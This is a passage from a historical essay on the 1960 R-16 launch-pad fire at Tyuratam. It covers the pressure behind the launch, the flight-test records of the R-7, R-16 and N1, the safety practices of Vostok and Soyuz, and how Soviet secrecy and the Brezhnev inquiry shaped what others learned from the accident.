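General Andrei Sokolov made a more modest request on 24 October, suggesting that Nedelin move away from the missile. Sokolov was a member of the commission and headed NII-4, the Ministry of Defence's main missile research institute. Nedelin called him a coward, and Sokolov took offence and left for Moscow. Leaving almost certainly saved his life, but it also removed one of the few senior people willing to speak up. He later succeeded Nedelin as the commission's chairman, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

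Even in the last minutes, an expert with doubts about the missile had to look for a private moment with its designer, Yangel. According to Chertok, the engineers Iosifiyan and Bogomolov joined Yangel for his cigarette break because they hoped to talk him into postponing the launch again. Iosifiyan was a leading specialist in electrical systems, the part of the missile that had been failing.

Nobody below Nedelin had a recognised power to halt the launch without the consent of those who wanted it to proceed. Objectors had to persuade either Nedelin or Yangel, the two people with the most to gain from an early flight. Khrushchev could have stopped it, but he was in Moscow and depended heavily on Nedelin's reports.

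### Why continuing looked reasonable

The choice on 23 October can be put as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that continuing ends in disaster, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of stopping. Continuing makes sense if

*p* × *L* < *C*, or equivalently *p* < *C* / *L*.

Suppose a manager cared only about the schedule. Stopping would have delayed the launch by at least 30 days, while the fire delayed the first successful launch by 101 days, from 24 October to 2 February. This manager should continue whenever the probability of disaster, *p*, is below 30/101, so he would accept a risk of nearly 30% to save a month.

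Counting lives makes the acceptable risk far smaller. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the loss from stopping is 1 unit, covering a missile and a month, and the loss from an explosion on a crowded pad is 200 units. Continuing then makes sense only if the probability of disaster is below 0.5 per cent.

| Situation | Probability of disaster | Loss | Expected loss | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
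| The decision-maker trusts the missile; crowded pad | 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The decision-maker takes the electrical faults seriously; crowded pad | 5% | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| The same faults; pad cleared of everyone without an essential task | 5% | 20 | 1 | 1 |

Two people who value lives equally can disagree about whether to stop a launch solely because the one who takes the missile's faults seriously thinks an accident is more likely than the one who trusts the missile. Clearing the pad reduces the expected loss by nine-tenths without giving up the missile or missing the anniversary deadline, and the safety rules already required it.

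Draining the missile had risks too, since the crew would have had to improvise a procedure and might have started a fire. The calculation should therefore use the extra risk of continuing rather than draining. If continuing carried a 5 per cent risk and draining 2 per cent, with the same people exposed, the difference would be 3 percentage points. Stopping would then avoid an expected loss of 6 units, still six times the cost. If draining was as dangerous as the repairs, the case for it would disappear, although a small crew could have drained the missile while everyone else stayed away.

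Nedelin probably thought the danger was tiny. He chose to sit 15 to 20 metres from the missile instead of on the distant viewing terrace, sharing the risk he imposed on others. If he had put that risk near the 5 per cent in the table, he would have been accepting about a one-in-twenty chance of death for a closer seat.

Underestimating the danger would explain both where Nedelin chose to sit and why he risked the crew and many of the program's best engineers, whom he needed for the next missile. It also fits the investigators' finding that the managers had too much confidence in the missile. Bravery could explain only where he sat. When people urged him to leave, according to Siddiqi, he asked, "What's there to be afraid of? Am I not an officer?" A man who had fought in two wars might have known the danger and thought it shameful to show fear, but that wouldn't explain why he risked the crew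 and engineers.

If so, exposing the person in charge to the danger is a poor safeguard. Nedelin had every reason to care whether the missile exploded, but that didn't help him understand its wiring. The danger also fell on people who had no say in whether a holiday launch was worth the risk. The official list of the dead includes 20 sergeants and other soldiers below officer rank.

Nedelin's closest associates defended his decision to go to the pad, saying it showed his dedication to the program. It was reasonable for a chairman to want to know why the launch was late. Oberg reports the testimony of a man who survived because Nedelin ordered him away once his work was done, so Nedelin did not want everybody to stay. Other veterans said that he distracted the crew and made the pad less safe.

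The critics are more convincing about the effects of Nedelin's presence. Yevgeny Ostashev led the tests of Korolev's R-7 and had no part in the R-16 launch. He came to Site 41 that day to get Nedelin's signature on the papers for a new R-7 launch site, and he died there. If Nedelin had been on the terrace, Ostashev would presumably have taken the papers there. But Smithsonian Magazine goes too far in calling Nedelin the man who caused the accident. He did more than anyone else to make the engineers' mistake deadly, but he didn't design the control system, and it was the commission's engineers who failed to see the danger in resetting the sequencer.

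### Schedule pressure at Cape Canaveral

American managers were racing too. In mid-February 1961 the Space Task Group, which was responsible for NASA's Mercury spacecraft, recommended putting an astronaut on the next Redstone rocket flight. Wernher von Braun, whose team had developed the Redstone, took the advice of his booster specialists and argued for one more flight without a crew. According to Siddiqi, NASA agreed and moved the first astronaut's launch from 25 April to early May.

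The extra test risked letting the Soviet Union fly a human first, because Korolev was hoping to launch a cosmonaut at about the same time. Nobody at NASA could have known in February that Yuri Gagarin would fly on 12 April, before either of the American dates. On Siddiqi's dates, the United States would not have been first even without the extra test.

Von Braun got the delay he asked for and Titov did not, but this is weaker evidence of a national difference than it seems. Von Braun was one of the most famous rocket engineers in the world, so the better Soviet comparison is Yangel, who apparently did not ask for a delay on 23 October. Von Braun also argued for only a short delay, weeks in advance, when no fuelled missile was corroding on the pad.

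Korolev's bureau took some similar precautions that spring. Before launching Gagarin, it flew two Vostok spacecraft of the type built for a cosmonaut, each carrying a dog and a mannequin. Workers halted preparations for the second flight to replace a faulty sensor in the rocket's third stage. However, the bureau had launched the first spacecraft before finishing its full-scale ground tests, which Siddiqi takes as clear evidence that it was trying to beat the Americans.

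The two test ranges differed in who controlled safety. The US Air Force ran the range at Cape Canaveral, and its range safety officer, who worked for the range rather than the missile's developers, could destroy any missile that strayed off course, whichever organisation had launched it. At the Soviet range, Gerchik took orders from the chairman of the R-16's own commission. But the American officer's power to destroy a missile in flight protected people along its path, not the crew around it on the pad. It is much less certain that a lieutenant colonel at the Cape could have ordered the head of a military service to leave his chair beside a fuelled missile.

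## What the Soviet program gained and lost by testing in flight

Nedelin and Glushko had both sat on the R-7's State Commission in 1957, so they had seen a missile fail repeatedly and then succeed. The R-16 followed much the same course. Although 12 of its 22 test launches in 1961 went wrong, it was in service a year after the fire. The N1, the giant rocket meant to take cosmonauts to the Moon, failed in all four of its launches, each time before its first stage separated. Fly-fix-fly suited the R-16 much better than the N1, and Korolev had already decided in 1960 that it was unsuitable for a spacecraft with a person on board.

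### The R-7's first flights

The R-7's engineers tested parts of the missile before its first launch. In the early summer of 1956 they put its radio control equipment on a smaller rocket, the R-5R, in place of the warhead, and flew it three times, according to Missilery.info's *Intercontinental ballistic missile R-7 (8K71) / R-7A (8K74)*. They also fired the R-7's complete first and second stages on a stand at Zagorsk, near Moscow. Ground tests showed, without the loss of a missile, that the engines had a specific impulse, a measure of how much push they get from their propellant, of 304 seconds instead of the expected 309 or 310. That was too low for the heavy satellite Korolev had planned. According to Siddiqi, the shortfall helped persuade him to build a simple satellite first, which became Sputnik.

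The first R-7 took off on 15 May 1957. Fuel leaked from a pump in one of the four boosters around the missile's core, heat from the neighbouring engines set it alight, and the booster broke away after about 98 seconds. The designer of the radio system that sent back measurements kept shouting for another three minutes that all was well, because signals were still arriving. Wreckage landed up to 400 kilometres away, according to Siddiqi. RussianSpaceWeb puts the crash at 3,197 kilometres, which is much too far for a missile that lost power so early and may be missing a decimal point. The engineers fitted heat shields in the tail of the next missile.

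That missile failed three launch attempts in June. A nitrogen valve stayed shut on the first two, and the engineers then found another valve in the wrong position because of an assembly error by Korolev's own bureau. Korolev tried to hide the error in technical language, but the commission's chairman, Vasily Ryabikov, saw through it. Fly-fix-fly depends on an honest account of each failure, because a designer who manages to blame somebody else's part for his own fault will leave that fault in the next missile.

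On 12 July a third missile began to spin rapidly around its long axis, and all four boosters came off after 33 seconds. Officials started to talk about cutting back the program. Then on 21 August the R-7 flew its full distance, but its dummy warhead broke up. About 500 men spent almost a week searching for the pieces and collecting them. The gaps between the first four flights shrank from 58 days to 40 and then to 17.

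A mechanic with a checklist could have found the wrongly assembled valve before anyone fuelled the missile. It is less clear whether more ground testing would have prevented the other two failures. Tests of the stages on a stand had already missed the leak, and because a stand holds a rocket still, it can't show what happens when the rocket starts to roll. The R-7 entered service on 20 January 1960, 32 months after its first flight.

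### The R-16's 22 launches

The R-16 went through the same stages in less than nine months. After the fire, Vladimir Sergeev, who replaced the dead Konoplev, led an upgrade of the control system before the next launch. General Sokolov, the commission's new chairman, made named people responsible for each technical problem and had the crews document every operation in the assembly building. The second missile reached the range on 1 January 1961 and took off on 2 February.

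The missile flew for 165 seconds before its second stage lost yaw control, which keeps the nose from swinging left or right. It crashed in Siberia, 530 kilometres north of Tomsk. Several accounts still call this the R-16's first successful launch, which is fair if success means leaving the pad safely and starting the second stage in the air. In October, the second stage had started on the ground. But the missile came nowhere near its target. The R-16's first flight of any kind thus came 101 days after the fire, and the first to go roughly as planned came on 16 May, 204 days after the fire.

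RussianSpaceWeb has a log of all the 1961 launches, which fall into four groups separated by pauses of at least three weeks.

| Dates in 1961 | Launches | Roughly as planned | What went wrong in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February to 21 April | 4 | 0 | Second stage lost yaw control; missile lost stability after the stages separated; second stage cut off early; missile went out of control at 85 seconds |
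| 16 May to 16 June | 5 | 2 | A first-stage engine gave no thrust (twice); the second stage's steering engine gave no thrust |
| 22 July to 13 August | 3 | 0 | Control system shut down the second stage early; missile veered more than 50 kilometres to the right (twice) |
| 4 September to 28 October | 10 | 8 | Second-stage engine failed; first-stage engine trouble |

Only two of the first 12 launches went roughly as planned, compared with eight of the last 10. Luck is unlikely to explain the improvement. If the ten good flights had fallen at random among the 22 launches, the chance of two or fewer in the first 12 would have been about 1 in 200. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because the dividing line was chosen after the results were known, but the missile clearly got better.

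Seven of the 12 failures involved the control system or an early shutdown of the second stage, and the other five involved engines. The engineers seem to have fixed the control faults, since none appears in the log after 13 August. They had less success with the engines. A first-stage engine failed to develop thrust on 24 May, and another did on 16 June. Engine trouble returned in September and October, even though both stages had fired on a stand before the first launch attempt. Stand tests can easily miss a fault that occurs once in every ten or twenty firings unless the engineers repeat them many times.

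The dates also suggest that the engineers learned from several flights at a time. The launches of 2 and 6 June were only four days apart, hardly enough time to study the recordings, let alone redesign a part. Some missiles must have flown before anyone had fixed the faults revealed by the previous flight. The longer pauses probably helped more. The control failures, for example, stopped after a 22-day gap in August. If the program had flown half as often and spent longer on each failure, it might have reached the same point with fewer missiles.

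The number of successful R-16 flights depends on how accurate a flight had to be to count. Ten flights went roughly as planned. The two that veered right in August bring the total to 12 if landing within 100 kilometres of the target is enough. None of the first 12 launches would pass a 5-kilometre limit, since even the good flights of 16 May and 2 June missed by about 8.6 and 10 kilometres. The two September flights with exact distances in the log both landed within a kilometre of the target.

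The government accepted the R-16 for service on 20 October, nine days after an engine failure and eight days before the test flights ended. By then only 8 of 20 launches had gone roughly as planned. Officials could reasonably give more weight to the recent launches, because the early missiles had faults that the later ones did not. Six of the eight launches since the start of September had worked, but eight is a small sample. A missile that worked only half the time would have about a one in seven chance of succeeding at least six times in eight launches. This uncertainty was tolerable in a deterrent, since an enemy could not safely assume that every missile would fail.

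Flight testing also didn't always move the danger away from people. The missile launched on 24 May fell 8 to 10 kilometres from its pad, and the one launched on 16 June fell 500 metres from a launch pad. The log lists no casualties. A missile falling that close might have damaged only concrete if crews had been in bunkers and everyone else had left, but Nedelin had ignored the rules requiring those precautions.

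The pattern repeated with the R-16U, a version for underground silos. On its first silo launch, in June 1962, the missile left the silo safely, but a steering engine then failed in flight. Several more flights had problems before the engineers solved them. By 1965 the Soviet Union had deployed 186 launchers for the two versions, so the factory had good reason to build missiles in quantity, and a test program could use up a couple of dozen.

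### Why the method failed the N1

The N1 weighed about 2,750 tonnes and had 30 engines in its first stage, compared with three in the R-16's. The program had no test stand for the assembled rocket, and its engineers never fired the whole first stage on the ground. Korolev's bureau, which developed the N1, had earlier fired the complete stages of a much simpler rocket, the R-7, at Zagorsk. *Soviet Moon rocket plunges to the ground after a minute in flight*, a history by RussianSpaceWeb, is therefore not quite right to present the lack of such tests as the way Soviet engineers had worked since the start of the space age.

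Before the N1 moon rocket's first launch in February 1969, the research institute TsNIIMash used the failure records of 30 Soviet missiles and launch vehicles to estimate the probability that the rocket would complete every task. The result was barely 1 per cent, or 16 per cent on the most optimistic assumptions. Yuri Mozhorin, the institute's director, thought it would be political suicide to present these numbers. He had his staff repeat the calculation without any failures caused by poor quality control or mistakes in operation, and got 67 per cent. Such a calculation would have excluded the R-16 fire almost entirely, since the fire came from flawed equipment and steps done in the wrong order.

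The State Commission was silent even after hearing the improved figure. Nikolai Pilyugin, who led the work on the control system, pointed out that nobody had the right to approve a launch with such a high chance of failure. He proposed dropping the statistics and relying on each senior manager's personal assurance that his own system would work. Most of the commission agreed. They had some reason to distrust a figure that the institute had just raised from 1 to 67 per cent, but the managers' assurances could not show how the systems would affect one another.

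General Kurushin, the military chief of the range, opposed the launch outright on 9 February and listed problems in the rocket and its ground equipment. The minister in charge called a break, during which officials pressed Kurushin and his superiors to reconsider. Marshal Krylov, the senior officer present, gave way on condition that the engineers fix everything Kurushin had listed. The range chief had objected in front of everyone this time, but he couldn't stop a launch that the program's leaders wanted.

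The N1 took off on 21 February and its engines stopped after 69 seconds. Much of the trouble came from KORD, an automatic system that monitored each engine and shut down any that seemed about to fail. RussianSpaceWeb traces the failure step by step:

- A third of a second after lift-off, electrical interference made KORD shut down a healthy engine, and it switched off the opposite one to keep the thrust balanced.
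- At six seconds, vibration tore a gas pipe off another engine.
- At 25 seconds, a fuel pipe broke and sprayed kerosene into the tail, where hot gas started a large fire by 55 seconds.
- The fire burned the insulation off power cables running beside KORD's own wiring. A false signal spread through the network, and KORD shut down the remaining 28 engines.

The designers had planned for engine failures. The first stage could lose four engines and still do its job, which meant it could survive two failures, each with its opposite engine switched off. Suppose, for illustration, that each engine had a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. The probability of three or more failures among 30 engines would be

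1 − (0.99³⁰ + 30 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹ + 435 × 0.01² × 0.99²⁸) ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3 per cent. On paper that looks very safe. But the calculation assumes that engines fail separately, whereas a single fire beside a shared cable stopped them all. An analyst who began with "all the engines stop" and worked backwards would have looked for exactly this kind of common cause. A ground firing might well have shown it too, because every step in the chain happened within the first 69 seconds and most of them needed only the engines, the pipes and the wiring to be running together.

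Mishin reportedly dismissed the failure as a random accident. Others were cheerful about how much they had learned, with some reason, because the rocket had stayed on course for a minute and sent back measurements of its loads and noise. Vladimir Barmin, who had built the launch complex, told his colleagues to carry on as long as they did not damage his expensive pads. In July the second N1 fell back onto its pad and destroyed it. The third flew in June 1971 and the fourth in November 1972, and both failed before the first stage had finished firing.

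| | R-16 in 1961 | N1, 1969–1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Test launches | 22 | 4 |
| Average gap between launches | 13 days | 15 months |
| Main engines in the first stage | 3 | 30 |
| Good flights among the first four | 0 | 0 |
| Good flights in all | 10 | 0 |

The R-16 and the N1 both failed in their first four flights, and if the government had cancelled the R-16 at that point, it would look as hopeless as the N1. But the R-16's four flights took 78 days, and the factory had more missiles on the way. The N1's four flights took three years and nine months, during which American astronauts landed on the Moon and removed the main reason for building it. The N1's managers seem to have expected a pace closer to that of the earlier missiles, since the program's schedule in 1969 had called for three more launches that year. The government cancelled the N1 in 1974.

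Each N1 flight also revealed less of what the engineers needed to know than an R-16 flight did. On the first N1 flight, the engines ran for 69 of the 597 seconds needed to reach orbit. The flight exposed several faults in the first stage but could not expose those in the upper stages, which never fired. The R-16's first flight had already reached the second stage. If a rocket has a dozen serious faults and each flight reveals the first two or three before ending in a crash, the engineers need at least four or five crashes to find them all, even if every repair works and introduces no new fault. The N1 program did not have that many rockets to lose. It would have gained far more than the R-16 from a ground stand, where engineers can stop a test before it destroys the rocket.

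### The exception for Vostok

Korolev set a different standard for Vostok, the spacecraft that carried Yuri Gagarin, after failures in the early test flights. In May 1960 an infrared sensor failed on an uncrewed Vostok. Engineers at Tyuratam wanted to use the backup system, which aimed the craft by the Sun, but the sensor's designer refused. The spacecraft was pointing the wrong way when its braking engine fired, so it went into a higher orbit instead of returning to Earth. On 28 July a booster engine broke down seconds after another launch, and the explosion killed two dogs.

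In late August, Korolev's engineers proposed a system that would let a cosmonaut escape at four stages of the climb to orbit. A flight that began on 19 August had already shown the value of backups. The infrared system failed again, but this time the controllers switched to the Sun sensor, and the dogs Belka and Strelka returned alive.

On 7 September 1960, Korolev and ten other designers and specialists signed a document on the crewed version, the Vostok-3A. It described the spacecraft's systems, laid out a normal flight step by step and gave plans for handling failures. One section listed the backups and safety measures for each major system, down to the small explosive cartridges on the ejection hatch. The document was effectively a hazard analysis done in advance. According to Siddiqi, the signatories stressed that the missile industry's usual management practices were no longer adequate,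 because failure was unacceptable.

The spacecraft alone had more than 6,000 transistors, about 800 relays and switches, and about 15 kilometres of cable, and 123 organisations worked on the project. Korolev could not inspect all of this himself, so the document made every designer, factory director and military manager responsible for part of it.

The Vostok document came almost seven weeks before the R-16 fire, so Soviet engineers already knew that some machines should not fly until someone has worked out what could go wrong. Glushko signed it while also serving on the commission for the R-16, whose control system had no circuit to block a stray start command. He and his colleagues knew how to do this kind of analysis but reserved it for the danger to a cosmonaut, even though the R-16 could kill far more people on the ground.

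The Vostok program was also in a race. Three days after the safety document, Dmitri Ustinov, head of the Military-Industrial Commission, and other leaders asked the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party (CPSU) for permission to fly a cosmonaut. In their letter, *Proposal from D. Ustinov et al to the CPSU CC on Human Spaceflight* (1960), they argued that letting the pilot share control with the automatic system would make the flight more reliable. Nedelin also signed the letter. On 11 October, the CPSU Central Committee (1960) approved a decree that set the flight for December.

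To save time, the engineers gave up some of the protection they had planned. The first design for the crewed Vostok had an escape capsule that would work up to an altitude of 90 kilometres and a separate control system for the return to Earth. RussianSpaceWeb's *Vostok flies dress rehearsal* recounts how the engineer Konstantin Feoktistov and his colleagues replaced the capsule with an open ejection seat, usable up to four or eight kilometres, and dropped the extra control system. Above that height, the cosmonaut would have to separate from the rocket inside the spacecraft. The simpler design also avoided some risk, because it relied mostly on parts that had already flown, while the new safety equipment would have needed test flights and could have brought new faults.

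Korolev then made two rules that the R-16 program lacked. He banned changes to the technical documents and operating instructions while crews were preparing the spacecraft for launch, and he required two completely successful uncrewed flights before a cosmonaut could fly. The program missed its December deadline after two more test flights failed that month. Both rehearsals in March 1961 worked well enough, although the first capsule landed 412 kilometres beyond its target, and Gagarin flew in April.

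Even so, the standard had gaps. The bureau left some ground tests, including those of the ejection seat and life support, until after the first rehearsal, and the designers did not formally approve the design until July 1961, three months after Gagarin's return. Vostok's engineers used flights to find faults, as they had with the R-7, but they planned for failures before they let a person fly.

### From Vostok to Soyuz 1

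The stricter standard began to slip while Korolev was still in charge. In 1964 his bureau adapted Vostok to carry a larger crew and called the new craft Voskhod. With several people on board, there was no weight to spare for ejection seats, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Voskhod had engines to soften its landing, but the crew could no longer eject if the rocket failed just after lift-off.

Spacecraft quality had also depended heavily on Korolev's personal attention. Astronautix's *Soviet Space Quality Assurance* says he hand-picked the best components for Vostok, and that quality in those years rested mainly on the chief designers' efforts. A decree of February 1961 laid the basis for military quality control, but new reliability standards were still needed in 1975. Choosing parts personally is much harder for several programs at once than for a few spacecraft, and the bureau had to manage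 without Korolev after he died in January 1966.

Soyuz, the next spacecraft designed to carry a crew, first flew in November 1966 with nobody aboard. Engineers had turned some of its small steering thrusters around to keep their exhaust from damaging the solar panels, which also required a change to the unit that controlled them. On the spacecraft that flew, the commands did not match the thrusters, and it could not steer properly. RussianSpaceWeb's *From bad to worse* notes that workers on Vostok had routinely checked the thrusters by blowing pressurised gas through them. Nobody did this on the first Soyuz, though it would easily have revealed the mistake.

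The engineers restored a gas test for the second Soyuz and tried to launch it on 14 December, 16 days after the first. The rocket's engines shut down at ignition, and the crew returned to the pad to make the rocket safe. Most of its systems were off, but the escape system, which could pull the capsule away from a failing rocket, still had power, and the gyroscopes it used to detect orientation were still spinning.

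A gyroscope keeps its direction in space while the Earth turns beneath it at a quarter of a degree a minute. After about 27 minutes the difference had grown to nearly seven degrees, so the rocket appeared to be toppling over and the escape system fired. Its charges ignited coolant from severed pipes, and the rocket burned and exploded on the pad. Most people got away in time because the fire spread slowly at first, but three men died.

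As with the R-16, a working device with live power did its normal job at the wrong moment, while people were around a fuelled rocket. The Soyuz engineers had seen part of the danger three days earlier, when coolant spilled and caught fire in a test of the escape system. The prototype in that test had empty fuel tanks, so the fire stayed small. The engineers thought the escape system was very unlikely to fire on the pad, and with a launch due they did not work out what would happen if it did.

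After the accident, engineers made thorough repairs. They made it possible to disarm the escape system remotely, put self-closing valves and fireproof insulation on the coolant lines, and tested the changes in a live firing on 12 April 1967. Soyuz 1 took off eleven days later with Vladimir Komarov on board.

Soyuz 1 should have stayed on the ground under Korolev's rule for Vostok. A third uncrewed Soyuz had flown in February and come back with a hole burned through its heat shield, so none of the three attempts had been a complete success. After the first attempt, Mishin and the head of cosmonaut training, Nikolai Kamanin, had concluded that a crew would make docking two spacecraft easier, and they saw no need for another uncrewed flight of the pair. Their reasoning had some merit, because a pilot can correct errors that an automatic system cannot, but a pilot can't repair a parachute. One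 of Soyuz 1's solar panels failed to open in orbit, and when Komarov came down early on 24 April, his main parachute stuck in its container and the reserve did not open properly. He died when the capsule hit the ground.

Two more uncrewed flights would have given the engineers two more chances to find the parachute fault without killing anyone, though they might not have exposed it, since the February capsule had come down safely under its own parachute. After Komarov's death, the bureau flew Soyuz several more times without a crew before putting another cosmonaut on board in October 1968.

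## Secrecy, the official inquiry and what other engineers could learn

The Soviet engineers who most needed to know about the 1960 R-16 fire generally did know, so the evidence that secrecy left later crews to die of mistakes somebody had already made is weaker than it looks. After the pad fire at the same range in December 1966, the Soyuz engineers repaired their escape system because they had worked out what went wrong with it. The Soviet public had still not heard about the R-16 fire. Secrecy did more direct harm at the range on the night of the R-16 fire, and it distorted what outsiders later believed about the cause.

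### The air-crash story and its end

Yangel's message reached the Kremlin that night. He reported up to a hundred or more casualties, several dozen of them dead, and said that the search for Nedelin was continuing. The next day the Soviet news agency TASS announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash. A short official communiqué in the newspapers of 26 October mentioned no other victims, and Nedelin's funeral took place in Red Square on 27 October.

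According to RussianSpaceWeb, officials advised the families of the other dead to say that their relatives had also died in an air crash. The lie was practical because a crash would explain a sudden death far from home and a body too badly burned to show. But it could work only on people who lived far away, since people saw the flashes up to 50 kilometres from the pad and many of the victims' families lived in the range's own town. The mass grave in the town had no memorial for three years.

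The hospital's doctors needed the truth most urgently. When buses brought in the injured, officials refused to say which "secret" chemical had poisoned the patients, and gave way only after several demands. Nobody has shown that the delay killed any of the 16 patients who later died, and their burns were so severe that it may have made no difference. But the range the hospital served had been preparing for the R-16 for months, and anyone doing a hazard analysis would have told the doctors about the propellants before fueling began.

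The air-crash story lasted about six weeks abroad. On 8 December 1960 an Italian news agency, Continentale, reported that a rocket explosion had killed Nedelin and 100 other people, and The New York Times picked up the report. Khrushchev mentioned the disaster in memoirs published in the United States in 1970. Soviet readers had to wait until April 1989, when the magazine Ogonyok published an article by Aleksandr Bolotin, an officer from the cosmodrome, as Mikhail Gorbachev's government was relaxing censorship. According to the summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*, workers had broken safety rules in their haste to develop the missile and had even welded on it while its tanks were full.

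Bolotin seems to have got the cause of the ignition wrong. In Oberg's summary of the article, a technician probably plugged the first stage's cable into the second stage's socket, so a normally harmless command started the wrong engine. The Los Angeles Times mentions only a distributor that workers were still installing. The 1960 investigators had traced the ignition to the sequencer reset. An engineer who believed the cable explanation might have given the two stages differently shaped plugs. That is a sensible precaution, but it would not have prevented the fire.

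In October 1990, a Soviet army newspaper reported that 165 people had died. The government had still released no technical details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *165 Reported Killed in 1960 Blast* (1990). The files stayed closed until later in the decade.

### What Western intelligence pieced together

The CIA had no evidence of an air crash in the Soviet Union on 24 October, but it did have signs of a failed launch and an explosion. Its analysts noticed that flights between Tyuratam and Dnepropetrovsk, where Yangel had his bureau, reached their highest recorded level the following week. An informant said that an aircraft factory had received an order for 60 or 70 aluminium coffins. Another report described a nuclear rocket engine and up to 300 dead.

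The analysts combined this evidence in a top-secret report in October 1965. The Guardian had just published a claim by Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who had spied for the West, that 300 people had died. According to The Space Review, the analysts dismissed the nuclear engine and concluded by elimination that a new type of missile had probably exploded. In a footnote they correctly identified it as the SS-7, the Western name for the R-16. Aerial photographs showed that anyone leaving the control bunkers had to pass the launch pad, and the analysts used this to explain the deaths. Their guess was reasonable, but most of the victims had already been on the pad, working or watching.

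The analysts had identified the missile without finding out why it caught fire. If the CIA had told American missile designers everything it knew, they would have learned little except to keep people away from a fuelled missile, and the US Air Force already limited who could be near one. In December 1960 a Titan I missile exploded while a crew was lowering it into its silo at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The explosion left a huge pit but injured nobody. The lack of injuries may have been partly luck, but it suggests that American crews lost little by not hearing about the R-16.

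Researchers without access to intelligence had to guess. In 1981 Oberg proposed that the rocket had been carrying a probe to Mars, because two Mars launches had failed at Tyuratam earlier that October. His proposal didn't explain why the ships that tracked the probes had already set course for home, or how the pad he had in mind could be in use again five weeks later.

Oberg's mistake also affected what a reader might learn about schedule pressure. A Mars launch must happen while the planets are in the right positions, and managers who miss that window have to wait about two years for the next one. Nedelin's deadline was a public holiday, and nothing physical prevented him from launching after it.

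### Brezhnev's inquiry

Khrushchev sent Brezhnev to Tyuratam with a group of experts and, according to his son, warned them not to rush to judgment. RussianSpaceWeb lists eight members besides Brezhnev, including Andrei Grechko, the first deputy minister of defence; Konstantin Rudnev, who chaired the state committee for defence technology; Dmitri Ustinov; and Ivan Serbin, who ran the party's department for the defence industry.

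These men could get an answer from any factory or officer in the country. But several of them also led the organisations that had ordered the missile or supervised its development. Lev Grishin, Rudnev's deputy, had helped to run the R-16 commission and was dying in hospital from his injuries while Rudnev investigated. In the conclusions that RussianSpaceWeb quotes, the investigators criticise the test managers for overconfidence but don't mention the holiday deadline.

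It is less clear who led the technical work. Serbin is listed first among the members, but he was a party official, and nobody is listed as technical head. Siddiqi mentions a technical commission that produced a preliminary report the day after the fire, so somebody was already examining the wreckage and wiring by then.

Brezhnev told the staff at the range that the commission did not intend to punish anybody, reportedly saying, "All guilty had been punished already." The promise was humane and sensible. Stalin's police had imprisoned rocket engineers about two decades earlier, and witnesses who feared the same treatment would have had good reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes. However, Brezhnev's remark implied that the guilty were among the dead and injured at the pad, and did not include anyone in Moscow who had been asking when the missile would fly.

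Accounts differ on whether anyone was held responsible. Smithsonian Magazine reports that no one was officially blamed, but another account, citing Chertok's memoir, says that someone named I. A. Doroshenko had to answer for the accident. Both could be true if the investigators named a person at fault without putting anyone on trial. Yangel blamed himself. When Khrushchev asked why he was still alive, he reportedly answered that he had walked away for a smoke and that it was all his fault. He later had a heart attack and was off work for months.

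The commission's timetable is harder to defend than its technical findings. It called for more tests and better safety measures, but it also wanted the damaged pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and test flights resumed in November. Konoplev, who had designed the control system, was dead, and Yangel was in hospital. The factory had up to five more missiles in production, which may have made a quick return look feasible, but the experienced people would take longer to replace.

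A November launch was defensible if the commission meant to rely on a new order of steps, but not if it also wanted the control system's design corrected first. The second missile flew on 2 February, at least two months later than planned. The commission had been too confident about how soon testing could resume, even though it had just criticised managers for overconfidence.

### Sokolov's new rules

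According to RussianSpaceWeb, General Sokolov, Nedelin's successor as chairman, made people personally responsible for technical problems and required full records of work in the assembly building. Better records might well have prevented the fire, because the crew could have reset the sequencer safely if someone had written down its position after the last tests and checked it before connecting the batteries. But the crew made the fatal decisions on the pad, so Sokolov's record-keeping rule would have helped only if crews kept equally careful records after rollout.

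Personal responsibility keeps people from leaving a problem unsolved on the assumption that it is somebody else's job, but it also gives them a reason to hide faults, as Korolev tried to do with his bureau's wrongly assembled valve in 1957. More importantly, no part broke at the moment of ignition in 1960, so each designer could honestly have vouched for his own. Someone also had to be responsible for what the parts would do together.

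The second crew took more time on the launch pad. The first missile spent 25 days in checks before its rollout and the second spent 23, so Sokolov's rules did not lengthen the work in the assembly building. The first crew had planned to launch two days after rollout, but the second missile stood on the pad for six days, through several delays, before it took off. That suggests the managers had become more willing to wait. One safe liftoff can't show how much the new rules helped, because the engineers had also upgraded the control system, and everyone involved must have remembered the October disaster.

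### Did secrecy lead to later accidents?

When an accident happens, the public needs to know enough to press for more care, engineers on other projects need to know the cause and the repair, and the crew at the launch pad needs to know what is leaking and which circuits are live. A government can hide an accident from the public and still tell engineers about it. In the 1970s, according to Oberg's *Uncovering Soviet Disasters* (1988), Soviet engineers preparing a joint spaceflight told their American colleagues about the air leak that had killed the three Soyuz 11 cosmonauts. The Soviet press had still not published the explanation when Oberg wrote.

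Word of the R-16 fire also spread within the Soviet rocket industry. Chertok heard about it from survivors, although he worked for a rival bureau. One of the managers who argued in 1966 about whether to drain a fuelled Soyuz on the pad had lost a brother in the fire. The museum at Tyuratam displayed a scorched notebook found on an engineer's body, and Oberg writes that workers had worn its wooden case smooth with their hands. He also says the museum's staff regularly received orders to destroy records.

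In 1989 Bolotin, an officer from the cosmodrome, published the wrong cause of the accident, perhaps because people who learn about an accident from stories tend to remember the horror better than the mechanism. His error is probably the best evidence that secrecy damaged technical knowledge, although the engineers who had to repair the R-16 clearly knew the real cause.

On 24 October 1963, exactly three years after the R-16 fire, fuel leaked in the launch silo of an R-9, the missile Korolev had proposed as a rival to Yangel's. A spark set off a fire that killed eight people, according to Russian Space News (2018), though other accounts give seven.

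Secrecy is a poor explanation for these deaths. The men worked at the range where the R-16 had burned, near a town with a mass grave, so they almost certainly knew about the earlier fire. A leak and a spark in a closed silo also have little in common with a sequencer reset. The closest similarity is that both times people were working near leaking propellant. Abiin and colleagues argue that the cultural and political influences behind the R-16 fire continued to endanger Soviet aerospace workers. If so, people could know all about an accident and still take similar risks because they were under the same pressures.

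Since 1963 the cosmodrome has scheduled no launches for 24 October, and crews avoid serious maintenance on that date. The custom honours the dead, but crews also need a year-round rule about leaks.

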